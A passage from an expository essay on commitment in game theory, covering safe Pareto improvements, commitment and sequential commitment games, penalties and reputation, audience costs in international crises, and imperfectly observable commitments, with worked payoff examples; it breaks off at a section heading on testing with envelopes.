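
| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
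| **Only Row demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Column demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Left alone, both commissions raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a devastating war. Suppose the countries instead forbid armies, but tell their commissions to act as if both demanding the desert were still worth −3 to each side, perhaps by paying the commissioners according to the first column of the table. The commissions then face the same choice and rewards as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

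Each country gives these instructions only on condition that the other does too, using a kind of device studied in the theory of program equilibrium. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16. Compared with that equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But neither country has to predict what the commissions will do, so they can agree to the change even if each is privately convinced that the other would have backed down.

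The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions weak, but acknowledge that the first becomes implausible if the delegates can make commitments of their own. The second may also fail, because names can affect choices, as they did when Schelling's subjects chose Grand Central Station. A commissioner may find it easier to risk a pretend war than a real one, even with the same pay at stake.

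Sometimes one player can make such a change alone. In another of their examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Robot 1 would rather steal a shared resource than use it properly, so Robot 2 wastes effort guarding it. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal but tell it to rank the projects as if it were stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Whichever projects the robots would have chosen, both players end up at least one point better off.

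### Why agents might still refuse

The delegates must still treat a collision as a disaster when they decide whether to try to commit. In the division of 10 with *q* at 0.8, suppose the players agree to take 2 each, rather than nothing, if both commitments hold. If they take this agreement into account when deciding, trying against a rival who tries is worth 3.08, while holding back is worth only 2.6. Both therefore try, 64 percent of the bargains end in a collision, and each player expects 3.08. When a collision left both with nothing and they randomised, each expected 3.2. The agreement makes them slightly worse off because it removes the reason to hold back.

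The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It suggests that agents will join such a scheme only if they can tell that joining won't lead the other side to demand more. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the desert example, the countries could replace war with a payoff of 1 each, but Row would prefer a rule that gives it the whole desert whenever both sides demand it. That rule is also a safe improvement, since Column would get 0 instead of −3. The countries would then be bargaining again, this time over which rule to adopt, although the outcomes they are choosing between are less terrible than war.

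DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that renegotiate to address both problems. Each program makes its original demand. If the demands clash and the other program can renegotiate too, both propose less destructive outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, each agent would choose such a program under certain assumptions, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. One assumption is that agents don't expect rivals that won't renegotiate to bargain harder against agents that will. Each agent must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances.

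Other papers study improvements that are easier to find or enforce. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider promises that players would visibly break during play, if they broke them at all, such as a promise to give up certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments, including payments to outsiders. One of their examples is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

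The drivers could each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, but always swerve on the road. They then pay each other whatever is needed to reproduce the payoffs of the real game. If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to an outsider and is left with −9, as if they had crashed. Their incentives are unchanged, but the outsider will pay in advance for the chance of receiving 24. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, that chance is worth 2/3, and the drivers can share the money. This works only if the outsider cannot influence what the drivers write and the drivers have made no other commitments before the sale.

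In tests on randomly generated two-player games, payments made safe improvements available much more often. They also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, because either player can pay the other.

Agents would have to pause to set up any of these schemes before they are locked into commitments, and a commitment race discourages pausing. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without outside help, but worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, could make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. Timing may matter most for "surrogate goals", where an agent makes its successor care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead. These arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

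## What happens when every side can commit

In the division of 10, the players' attempts to commit conflicted because they were simultaneous. Schelling's examples avoid this by letting one player commit while the other can only respond. In most real disputes, nobody is assigned to commit first, and every side is free to commit. Game theorists have worked out what happens then under several sets of rules, usually assuming that commitments are binding and visible to everyone. The results range from guaranteed coordination to outcomes that are worse for everyone than if nobody could commit.

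### Ruling actions out

Most of the commitments discussed so far fix a single action, but many real ones only exclude some actions. A candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than 2 percent can still raise them by 1 percent or cut them. A firm that builds a small factory can't produce more than the factory's capacity, but it can produce less.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies the two-stage game described earlier, in which players openly discard some of their strategies and then play with the rest. A player's commitment can range from none, if it keeps every strategy, to complete, if it keeps only one.

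Giving up an action can help both players, as in this example from Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| **Row: Down** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Right is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row expects Right and plays Down, and each gets 1. If Column gives up Right, Row can safely play Up, and each gets 3. Column benefits from giving up its best action because that action kept Row from playing Up.

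The same move fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because Row would defect if Column could only cooperate. But Renou shows that commitment can lead to efficiency when the players repeat the game a fixed number of times. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for responding to earlier moves, so a player can bind itself to a response by discarding some plans, which it can't do in a single simultaneous round.

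The freedom to commit doesn't guarantee the good outcome, though. Suppose that in the game above Row commits to Down and Column commits to Right at the same time. If Column had committed to Left instead, Row would still have played Down and Column would have got 0. Neither player gains by changing its commitment alone, so the outcome with 1 each is still an equilibrium, alongside the better one that the first stage adds.

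### Choosing from a range

*Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) identifies exactly which outcomes two players can reach in one class of games. Each player picks a number from a range, such as a price or a tax rate. For any number the other player picks, a player has one best choice, and their payoff falls as they move further from it in either direction. A player commits by narrowing the range they can pick from. The class includes the quantity and price markets discussed earlier, but not games with a short list of actions, such as the stag hunt.

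The players can always reach any equilibrium of the original game. Each rules out every number except its equilibrium number, and neither could have done better against the other's fixed number. They can also always reach the outcome that would result from either player leading. The leader commits to the number that does best against the follower's best replies, and the follower rules nothing out, so it can make its best reply.

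The agents can often reach outcomes in between as well. Bade and colleagues apply the theory to two countries that tax mobile capital. Each can attract capital by undercutting the other, so both end up with lower rates than they would like. No court can force them to keep a treaty, but each country can limit its own tax rate by law.

Suppose the countries' payoffs follow the same formula as the price-setting firms' profits. Without commitments, both set a rate of 4 percent and get 32. Now suppose Country 1 fixes its rate at 4.2 percent and Country 2 rules out any rate above 4.05 percent, which is its best reply to 4.2 percent. Country 1 gets 32.13 and Country 2 gets 32.81, both slightly more than without commitments. Country 1 would not have gained by fixing a higher rate, because Country 2 could not have raised its own rate in response. A lower rate would have been worse for Country 1, because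 Country 2 would have lowered its rate too.

The two players would get 36 each if both charged 6 percent, but they can't reach that outcome, because if both committed to 6, either could have got 40.5 by committing to 4.5 instead. Bade and colleagues show that in any outcome the players can reach, at least one player is making its best reply to the other. If neither were, each would be at the edge of the range it had allowed itself. Either could then have done better by setting that edge slightly nearer to its best reply, because the other would have stayed at its own limit.

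Bade and colleagues prove in a 2006 version of the paper that the outcomes are almost never efficient when payoffs change smoothly. A player making its best reply loses very little by moving slightly away from it, and the move can help the other player a good deal. In the tax example, both countries would gain by moving from 4.2 and 4.05 percent to 4.3 percent, which would give each of them 33.11.

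In the games that Bade and colleagues study, players do no better by committing in small steps, with each risking little until the other responds. Only the final actions matter in these games. The last commitment that makes a difference is open to the same objection as a commitment made in a single round, since a player could have stopped a little short. The players could therefore have reached any gradual outcome by making their final commitments at the start. Gradual commitment does lead to an efficient outcome, or close to it, in some models of repeated contributions to a joint project, but payoffs in those models depend on the steps along the way.

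The outcome in the tax example improves on the original equilibrium, but so would letting one country lead. Bade and colleagues also give a game in which commitment to a range helps both players, although leadership by either would hurt the other. Each player picks a number from 0 to 2, and each unit Player 1 chooses lowers Player 2's payoff by about 20.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **No commitments** | 1.33 | −19.52 |
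| **Player 1 leads** | 2.67 | −26.67 |
| **Player 2 leads** | 0 | −0.11 |
| **Player 1 rules out numbers below 8/9, and Player 2 commits to 1/9** | 1.78 | −17.79 |

When Player 2 leads, it picks a number so high that Player 1's best reply is 0. Player 1 can prevent this by ruling out every number below 8/9. Player 2 then does best by committing to 1/9, and Player 1's best reply is 8/9, slightly less than Player 1 would have chosen without any commitments. Player 1 has protected itself without committing to a single number. Such cases are fairly special. If each player's payoff always rises, or always falls, with the other's number, they can arise only when at least one player's best reply sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the other's number grows.

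### Making commitment slightly costly

If the original game has a good and a bad equilibrium, both remain in Renou's two-stage game. Dutta and Ishii change the rules in ways that can remove the bad equilibrium.

First, every commitment carries a small penalty, never large enough to change which outcome a player prefers. For example, an army that burns a bridge loses the bridge. Second, players can make commitments over several rounds. Third, a player can give up, without penalty, its right to make more commitments, as a politician might refuse to comment further. The original game begins once every player who can still commit has declined to.

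In the game with Up and Down, if committing has a small cost, it is no longer an equilibrium for Row to commit to Down and Column to commit to Right. Column would play Right against Down anyway, so it can avoid the cost by not committing. If Row alone commits to Down, it can avoid the cost in the same way. If nobody commits and each expects 1, Column would do better to give up Right and get almost 3 after the cost, so the only equilibrium outcome remaining is the one with 3 each.

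The same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. Suppose making a commitment lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, and each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare.

- If both commit to the hare, each gets 6.9. Either could get 7 by not committing, because it would hunt hare against a committed hare hunter anyway.
- If only one commits to the hare, it gets 6.9. It could have committed to the stag, which the other would then have joined, and got 8.9.
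- If neither commits and both hunt hare, each gets 7. Either could have got 8.9 by committing to the stag.

The hunters must therefore end up hunting the stag, and they can do so without anyone committing. If Column had expected both to hunt hare, it would have given up 0.1 to commit to the stag, so Row can infer from Column's silence that Column expects the stag. Aumann objected that a hare hunter would announce "stag" too, so the announcement conveys nothing. Silence is informative here because a player who expected both to hunt hare would lose 1.9 by staying silent.

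In games with more actions, players also need the option to give up committing. Dutta and Ishii describe a game with four ways to coordinate, which give the two players 10 and 13, 5 and 7, 4 and 3, or 2 and 2. Without the option, both players might rule out the best two and settle for 4 and 3, because each fears that holding back would leave them both with 2. Waiting a round wouldn't help, because the player who waited would only have to make the same commitment later.

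When one player gives up committing, the other is in control and wants the best outcome still available, which is also the best for the player who gave up. The player who gave up does at least as well as before and saves the cost of a commitment, so neither player has a reason to help rule out the best outcomes. A small cost does not work either if there is only one round. In the same game, the players might then get stuck at 5 and 7.

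Dutta and Ishii prove that, with all three rules, the efficient outcome is the only possible one in pure coordination games, where the players rank every outcome in the same order. The same is true of a family of games, including the stag hunt, that have several equilibria which both players rank alike. The proof assumes that players don't randomise over their commitments. If they do, inefficient outcomes can occur. Dutta and Ishii defend the assumption partly on the grounds that an equilibrium without randomised commitments always exists when no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The result also requires that giving up the right to commit costs less than committing, which may not be true in practice.

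### When the same rules do harm

The guarantee doesn't extend to games in which the players' interests diverge more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only outcome is still mutual defection. Commitment can even spoil a game that would have gone well without it:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 8, 8 | 10, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Row: C** | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | −1, −1 |

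A is the best action for each player whatever the other does, so without commitments they get 8 each. Dutta and Ishii show that with commitments, both may instead rule out A at the start and play B, for 6 each before costs. If Row alone kept A, Row would play it. Column, left with B and C, would respond with C, and Row would get 4. Each player rules out its best action because it expects the other to do the same. The outcome with 8 each is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

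Extra rounds can matter in these games too, unlike in those of Bade and colleagues. Consider this one:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | −3, 2 |
| **Row: B** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Row: C** | 7, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Without commitments, the only equilibrium gives each player 1. Both would get 3 if they played A, but Row is tempted to play C and Column to play B. If Column gives up B first, Row commits to C and gets 7, while Column loses 3. If Row gives up C first, Column can safely give up B, and both then play A. A single round of commitments can't achieve this. Dutta and Ishii suggest that some negotiations may need gradual concessions for the same reason. Selfish players can make these concessions, even though they look like exchanges of goodwill, but they can also fail to, because the outcome with 1 each remains possible.

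### Committing one decision at a time

In that game the players have to find the right order themselves. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) ask whether a mediator could set an order in advance that always leads to an efficient outcome. The mediator knows who could move when, but not how the players value the outcomes. It enforces any commitments they choose to make but can't require them to make any.

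In the games studied, players move in turn and see every earlier move. At each point where a player might have to decide, a mediator invites that player to commit to an action. The player may decline.

Suppose two parties in a coalition will vote on two laws, and each law needs both parties' votes to pass. Each party decides the fate of one law, which it slightly dislikes, and badly wants the other law to pass. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 3 each if both laws pass and 1 each if both fail. Party 1 decides first. Without commitments, Party 2 would vote down its law whatever Party 1 had done, so Party 1 votes down its own law too.

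Now suppose Party 2 commits to supporting the second law if Party 1 supports the first. Party 1 then gets 3 by supporting the first law and only 1 by blocking it, so both laws pass.

Arieli and colleagues call these commitments unconditional because each one fixes a single action at a single point in the game. But the game reaches that point only if Party 1 has cooperated, so the effect is the same as a promise to cooperate if Party 1 does. The commitment doesn't have to state this condition, as it would in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, because the order of moves already imposes it.

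Here any order of commitments works. In another of their examples, the order matters. Row moves first, and Column sees the move and replies:

| | Column's first option | Column's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row goes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without commitments, if Row went left, Column would take 4 and leave Row with 1. Row therefore goes right, and each gets 2, although both would prefer 3.

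Suppose the mediator invites Row to commit first. If Row declines, Column will commit to its first option whichever way Row goes. Going right would then give Row nothing, so Row would have to go left and accept 1. Row avoids this by committing to go right before Column can make the threat. Column's best response is then its second option, which leaves them with 2 each.

A better order starts at the end of the game. Working one branch at a time, the mediator invites a commitment at a decision point only after finishing with every point that could follow it. Arieli and colleagues prove that this order leads to a single, efficient outcome in any two-player game of this kind where players aren't indifferent between different outcomes. The mediator doesn't need to know which player acts at which point.

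An efficient outcome can leave one side worse off than if nobody could commit. In the last example, the better order lets Column commit to its first option whichever way Row moves. Row then goes left, and the payoffs are 1 for Row and 4 for Column. This is efficient because no outcome would give Column more than 4, but Row gets less than the 2 it would have got without commitments.

In other games, both players gain. Suppose that Row and Column take turns deciding whether to stop, with Row going first. If Row stops at once, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. The payoffs, in the same order, are 1 and 4 if Column stops at the second turn, 4 and 3 if Row stops at the third, 3 and 6 if Column stops at the fourth, and 6 and 5 if nobody stops. Without commitments, Row stops at once, because each player expects the other to stop at the next opportunity.

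When the players commit in reverse order, starting from the last turn, Column first commits to stopping at the fourth turn. Row then commits to continuing at the third. Row would get 4 by stopping there, but without this commitment Column would stop at the second turn and leave Row with less. They reach the fourth turn, where Row gets 3 and Column gets 6.

### More than two players

Arieli and colleagues prove that in games like the last one, where each player can only stop or carry on, the backwards order works for any number of players. For more general games, they construct a four-player structure for which every order of commitments leads to an inefficient outcome under some payoffs. A 2015 version of the paper leaves the three-player case open.

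The example shows how a player can gain by destroying an option that is good for everybody. Player 1 either chooses Branch A or lets Player 2 choose between Branches B and C.

| | Who controls it | Possible payoffs to Players 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Branch A** | Player 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 or 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **Branch B** | Player 4 | 4, 4, −3, 4 or 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **Branch C** | Player 3 | 2, 5, −2, −2 or −1, −1, −1, −1 |

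Player 3 commits first, on Branch A, and chooses 1 for everyone rather than 3 because it wants to stop Player 4 from offering 4, 4, −3, 4 on Branch B. Player 3 can only do this by offering 2, 5, −2, −2 on Branch C, which would hurt Player 4 as well.

If Branch A is worth 3, this threat is not credible, because Player 1 would rather take 3 than let Player 2 choose Branch C. If Branch A is worth only 1, Players 1 and 2 would both accept Branch C. Player 4 therefore backs down and makes Branch B worth 0, and Player 1 takes Branch A. Everyone gets 1, and Player 3 avoids −3.

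In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) avoids the impossibility by letting the players vote on commitments. In each round, they announce commitments one after another, which take effect only if everyone accepts them. If anyone refuses, they move on to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play without commitments. With enough rounds, the outcome is efficient for any number of players, again provided that they aren't indifferent between outcomes. No player will accept less than it expects from refusing, but as long as the expected outcome is inefficient, one more round lets the players propose something better for all of them.

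The veto also protects each player from ending up worse off than they would be without any commitments, which the backwards order doesn't do. But commitments that need everyone's approval are no longer unilateral, and are closer to a contract that the players negotiate in stages.

### Who sets the rules

Whether freedom to commit helps depends partly on details that seem minor. A cost of 0.1 is enough to rule out the hare in the stag hunt, but in games with more actions the players may also need several rounds and the option to give up committing. In Bade and colleagues' example, both players gain when they can commit to a range, whereas if either one led, the other would be hurt. Changing the order can change the payoffs from 2 each to 1 and 4, and adding two players can mean that no order works.

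These details matter less when the players want the same thing. In the stag hunt, they need no mediator, and neither minds who commits first. When their interests conflict, someone may have to set the order, and the order can decide who benefits. In the battle of the sexes, players who can't agree on where to meet may find it just as hard to agree on who commits first.

The positive results also assume that players correctly anticipate one another's commitments. In the battle of the sexes, two players who are both certain to commit to their own favourites aren't in equilibrium, because either would do better to stay uncommitted and join the other. Players can still both commit this way by mistake, and if commitments always hold, neither can then back out.

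## What makes a declaration credible and informative

Most of the results in the previous section assume that commitments hold and that everyone can see them. In practice, listeners have to judge whether the speaker will want to keep its word when the time comes and, if not, whether the consequences of breaking it would be enough to deter the speaker. They also have to be able to check what the speaker does, and the declaration must be precise enough for them to act on.

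A self-committing announcement is credible without a penalty for breaking it, because the speaker will want to carry it out once others believe it. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma isn't self-committing, so something else has to make it credible.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose Row promises to cooperate and will owe a penalty *L* if it defects.

- If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by keeping the promise and 4 − *L* by breaking it.
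- If Column defects, Row gets 0 by keeping the promise and 1 − *L* by breaking it.

Row gains one point by breaking its promise, whatever Column does, so it will keep the promise if the penalty *L* is above 1. Column can then believe Row, but will cooperate only if it faces a similar penalty or if Row's promise is conditional.

The penalty must be larger if Row might escape it. If others notice and punish only half of all breaches, *L* must be above 2. Mistakenly punishing those who keep their word also raises the penalty needed. Suppose others punish 90 percent of those who break their word, but also 20 percent of those who keep it. Breaking the promise then raises Row's chance of punishment by only 70 percentage points, so *L* must be above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

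### When reputation is enough

People who meet repeatedly can punish each other without outside help by refusing to cooperate again. Suppose Row and Column repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one.

- If Row always keeps its promise, it gets 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *δ*).
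- If Row breaks it now, it gets 4 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which equals 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* leaves 3 for keeping the promise and 4 − 3*δ* for breaking it, so keeping it is at least as good when *δ* is 1/3 or more. The discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the players will meet again. A perfectly patient player would keep its word if there were always at least a one in three chance of another round.

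Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, so the players need some way to settle on cooperation. A plain announcement might be enough when *δ* is above 1/3, because Row then wants to keep its promise if Column believes it and cooperates.

The figure of 1/3 is low partly because Column finds out about the breach at once. As Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out, reputation requires accurate monitoring as well as patient players. If Column takes *n* rounds to find out, Row collects an extra point in each of them before it loses anything. The condition becomes *δ*ⁿ ≥ 1/3:

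| Rounds until Column finds out | Smallest discount factor that keeps Row honest |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.33 |
| **2** | 0.58 |
| **5** | 0.80 |
| **10** | 0.90 |

The temptation to break the promise may also grow. If Row's payoff from breaking it rises from 4 to 10, *δ* must be at least 7/9 even when Column finds out immediately. Patell and Guest's worry about governments that grow more powerful after promising restraint is an example.

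A threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts Column as much as Row. After a breach, both would do better to start cooperating again. If Row expects Column to forgive after a single round of mutual defection, the punishment reduces Row's payoff by only 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2 for the promise to be credible.

### What a costly declaration reveals

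Listeners can learn something about the speaker from a penalty before anyone acts. In Baliga and Morris's investment example, Firm 2 learned nothing from talk when each firm gained 1 from the other's investment, because Firm 1 would claim a low cost whatever its real cost was.

Now suppose Firm 1 can promise to invest and will owe 2 if it doesn't. A high-cost firm that made this promise and broke it could gain 1 from Firm 2's investment but would owe 2, and keeping the promise would be even worse for it, so it does better to say nothing. A low-cost firm is willing to make the promise because it expects to invest and get 11. Firm 2 can therefore believe the promise, both firms invest, and nobody pays the penalty.

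A fee that Firm 1 pays just for speaking would also work here. At a fee of 2, a high-cost firm would lose 1 by speaking, while a low-cost firm would still end up with 9. The fee requires no later enforcement, but even an honest firm has to pay it. It also can't change what the speaker will want to do afterwards. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Row would gain a point by defecting no matter how much it had spent on announcing that it would cooperate.

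Penalties can also answer Aumann's objection to talk in the stag hunt. If Row plans to hunt hare, it gains at most one point by persuading Column to hunt the stag. Suppose Row must pay a penalty of 1.10 points if it announces "stag" and then hunts hare. A hare hunter would then get at most 6.90 by making the announcement and at least 7 by staying silent. So if Column hears the announcement, it can infer that Row means to hunt the stag, and do the same.

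This requires a much smaller penalty than forcing Row to hunt the stag would. If Row were sure that Column would hunt hare, only a penalty above 7 would keep Row hunting the stag. The smaller penalty works only if Column reasons about why Row chose to speak and Row expects Column to do so. It also has to exceed what a dishonest speaker would gain, and listeners may not know how much that is.

### Audience costs

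Political leaders often make threats that no court will enforce. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) proposed that a leader's own public may enforce them instead. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down, beyond the loss from conceding the issue itself. In Fearon's model, two leaders in a crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs rise as the confrontation goes on.

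As a simpler example of how these costs might matter, suppose a leader can stay quiet and get 0, or threaten an opponent and get 10 if the opponent yields. If the opponent resists, fighting is worth 2 to a determined leader but −4 to a hesitant one. Either leader loses *a* by backing down.

- If *a* is 0, a hesitant leader can bluff for free, so a threat says nothing about which kind of leader made it.
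- If *a* is 3, a hesitant leader would still back down when the opponent resists. Bluffing now pays only if the chance that the opponent will yield is above 3/13, or about 23 percent.
- If *a* is 6, even a hesitant leader would rather fight than back down, so making the threat commits it to fighting.

Audience costs can thus reveal how determined a leader already was, or give the leader a new reason to fight. Fearon's theory includes both effects and implies that democracies should tend to prevail in crises because their leaders answer to the public. It also implies that if both leaders commit themselves too firmly to back down, before learning how determined the other is, they may go to war over something neither thought worth fighting for.

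In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to look for audience costs, the extra disapproval leaders face when they make a threat and back down rather than stay out of a crisis. Respondents judged hypothetical leaders who had done one or the other. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were higher when the leader had escalated further before backing down. Many of those who disapproved mentioned the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence, as the theory predicts.

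But an audience cost above zero may not be enough to make a threat credible. Trager (2024) points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare audience costs with the political cost of going to war. In the example above, a hesitant leader facing an audience cost of 3 still backs down, because the cost of fighting is 4.

### Do leaders really tie their hands this way?

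Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for evidence of audience costs and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid threats that would lock them in, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether the leader is consistent. The public may also want a leader to defend national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. And authoritarian opponents don't seem to reason about a democratic leader's audience as the theory requires.

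The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use force. Snyder and Borghard couldn't find a clear case. The Suez crisis of 1956 had the clearest ultimatum of the crises they considered, yet the public did not punish the leader for backing down.

The Cuban missile crisis is also weak evidence for audience costs. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and his advisers later worried about the political consequences of doing nothing. But 70 percent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba even before they learned about the missiles, so Kennedy would have suffered politically for looking weak whether or not he had issued a warning. Snyder and Borghard see little sign that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, considered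 audience costs.

In another case, President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, when only 31 percent of Americans supported intervention. His opponents in Haiti gave in anyway, and they can't have done so because they thought voters would punish him for not invading.

It is hard to draw firm conclusions from such cases. If audience costs are high, sensible leaders will make only threats they expect to succeed or are willing to carry out, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes back down, and that audience costs add credibility only if a leader risks incurring them. But they also find that leaders avoid clear threats, which is partly what we would expect if leaders were punished for breaking them. Their evidence is stronger against the claim that audience costs usually decide crises than against the claim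 that some leaders incur them.

Whether the public punishes a leader also depends on what it knows. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory needs a free press because people cannot otherwise reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. Snyder and Borghard describe a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could shape how the public saw the crisis, for instance by citing new information. Voters may reasonably forgive a leader who learned something important. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, attributes audience costs to such judgements, with citizens punishing leaders for policies they would have rejected if they had known what the leader knew. But a leader who expects to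 find an excuse has less to lose by bluffing.

### Precise pledges and vague ones

Leaders can also protect themselves by wording threats vaguely. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case of a threat committing a leader who wasn't already committed. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a particular military action. Vague wording lets a government claim that the other side did something slightly different from what the threat covered, or that a minor gesture such as boycotting the Olympics carried out the threat. During the missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the government had promised only to act, not to invade.

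In the prisoner's dilemma, a vague pledge to cooperate can be less credible than a precise one. Suppose Row incurs a penalty of 2 if it breaks its pledge and observers agree that it did. They agree 90 percent of the time when the pledge was precise, but only 40 percent of the time when it was vague. The expected penalty for breaking the precise pledge is 1.8, which is more than the one point Row would gain by defecting, so Row keeps its word. The expected penalty for breaking the vague pledge is only 0.8, so Row defects.

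This precision hurts the speaker when circumstances change. If keeping the promise would reduce Row's payoff by 5 instead of 1, Row would break it and still expect to lose 1.8, even if everyone would have been better off with a promise that excluded such a case. In an international crisis, such a mistake could lead to war. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders use ambiguous threats partly because they are still finding out what the opponent wants and how far it will go.

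A speaker can commit and still keep some flexibility by stating the exceptions in advance. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft. A threat worded to apply only if the aircraft arrived would have lapsed without the administration breaking it. But others have to be able to tell whether an exception applies, or the speaker can falsely claim that it does.

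The amount of detail needed also depends on what the listener has to do. A country that receives a vague threat may give in because the risk seems too high, even if it doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. People who want to meet need more detail. In Farrell and Rabin's dinner example, if Susan says only that she will be at one of the three good restaurants, Roberto has a one in three chance of finding her. Their average payoff is then 1, no more than they would get by both going to the station without talking.

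Another weakness of precise pledges is that a speaker can keep to the wording while defeating the purpose. A country that promises to tax capital at 6 percent or more can keep that rate in its law and give the money back through exemptions. Listeners therefore have to ask whether the terms they can measure reflect what they care about.

### When the listener might misread the action

Even a speaker that can't undo its commitment has to make others see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest doubt about what the leader has done can eliminate the advantage of leading. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, a small version of the quantity market in which Row would like to expand and make Column yield:

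| | Column: Yield | Column: Resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Expand** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Row: Hold** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose at the same time, holding is better for Row whatever Column does. Column therefore resists, and each gets 4. If Column sees Row's choice before choosing, Row expands, Column yields, and Row gets 5.

Now suppose Column sees a signal of Row's choice that is right 99 percent of the time. Row cannot be certain to expand in equilibrium. If it were, Column would know this, so it would treat the signal "hold" as an error and yield anyway. But if Column yields whatever it sees, Row can hold and get 6. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the original one, where Row holds, Column resists whatever it sees, and each gets 4.

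In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one of these, Row expands 99 percent of the time. Column always yields when it sees "expand", and yields about 49 percent of the time when it sees "hold".

Column has no reason to change its strategy. When it sees "hold", it is equally likely that Row expanded and the signal was wrong (0.99 × 0.01) and that Row held and the signal was right (0.01 × 0.99), so yielding and resisting are both worth 2.5. Row has no reason to change either, because it expects about 4.99 whether it expands or holds. Row gets almost as much as a perfectly visible leader would. Because Row occasionally holds, Column has a reason to pay attention to the signal.

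In a third equilibrium, Row expands only 1 percent of the time and gets about 4.01, so the argument depends on which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to the leader's preferred outcome. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, instead studied players who adapt over time, and found that almost all the learning processes they tried allow the outcome with no advantage for the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that other games with small noise typically still have an equilibrium close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise. However, Turocy finds that in Bagwell's example the equilibrium that favours the leader requires a signal that is right at least three quarters of the time.

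### Testing it with envelopes

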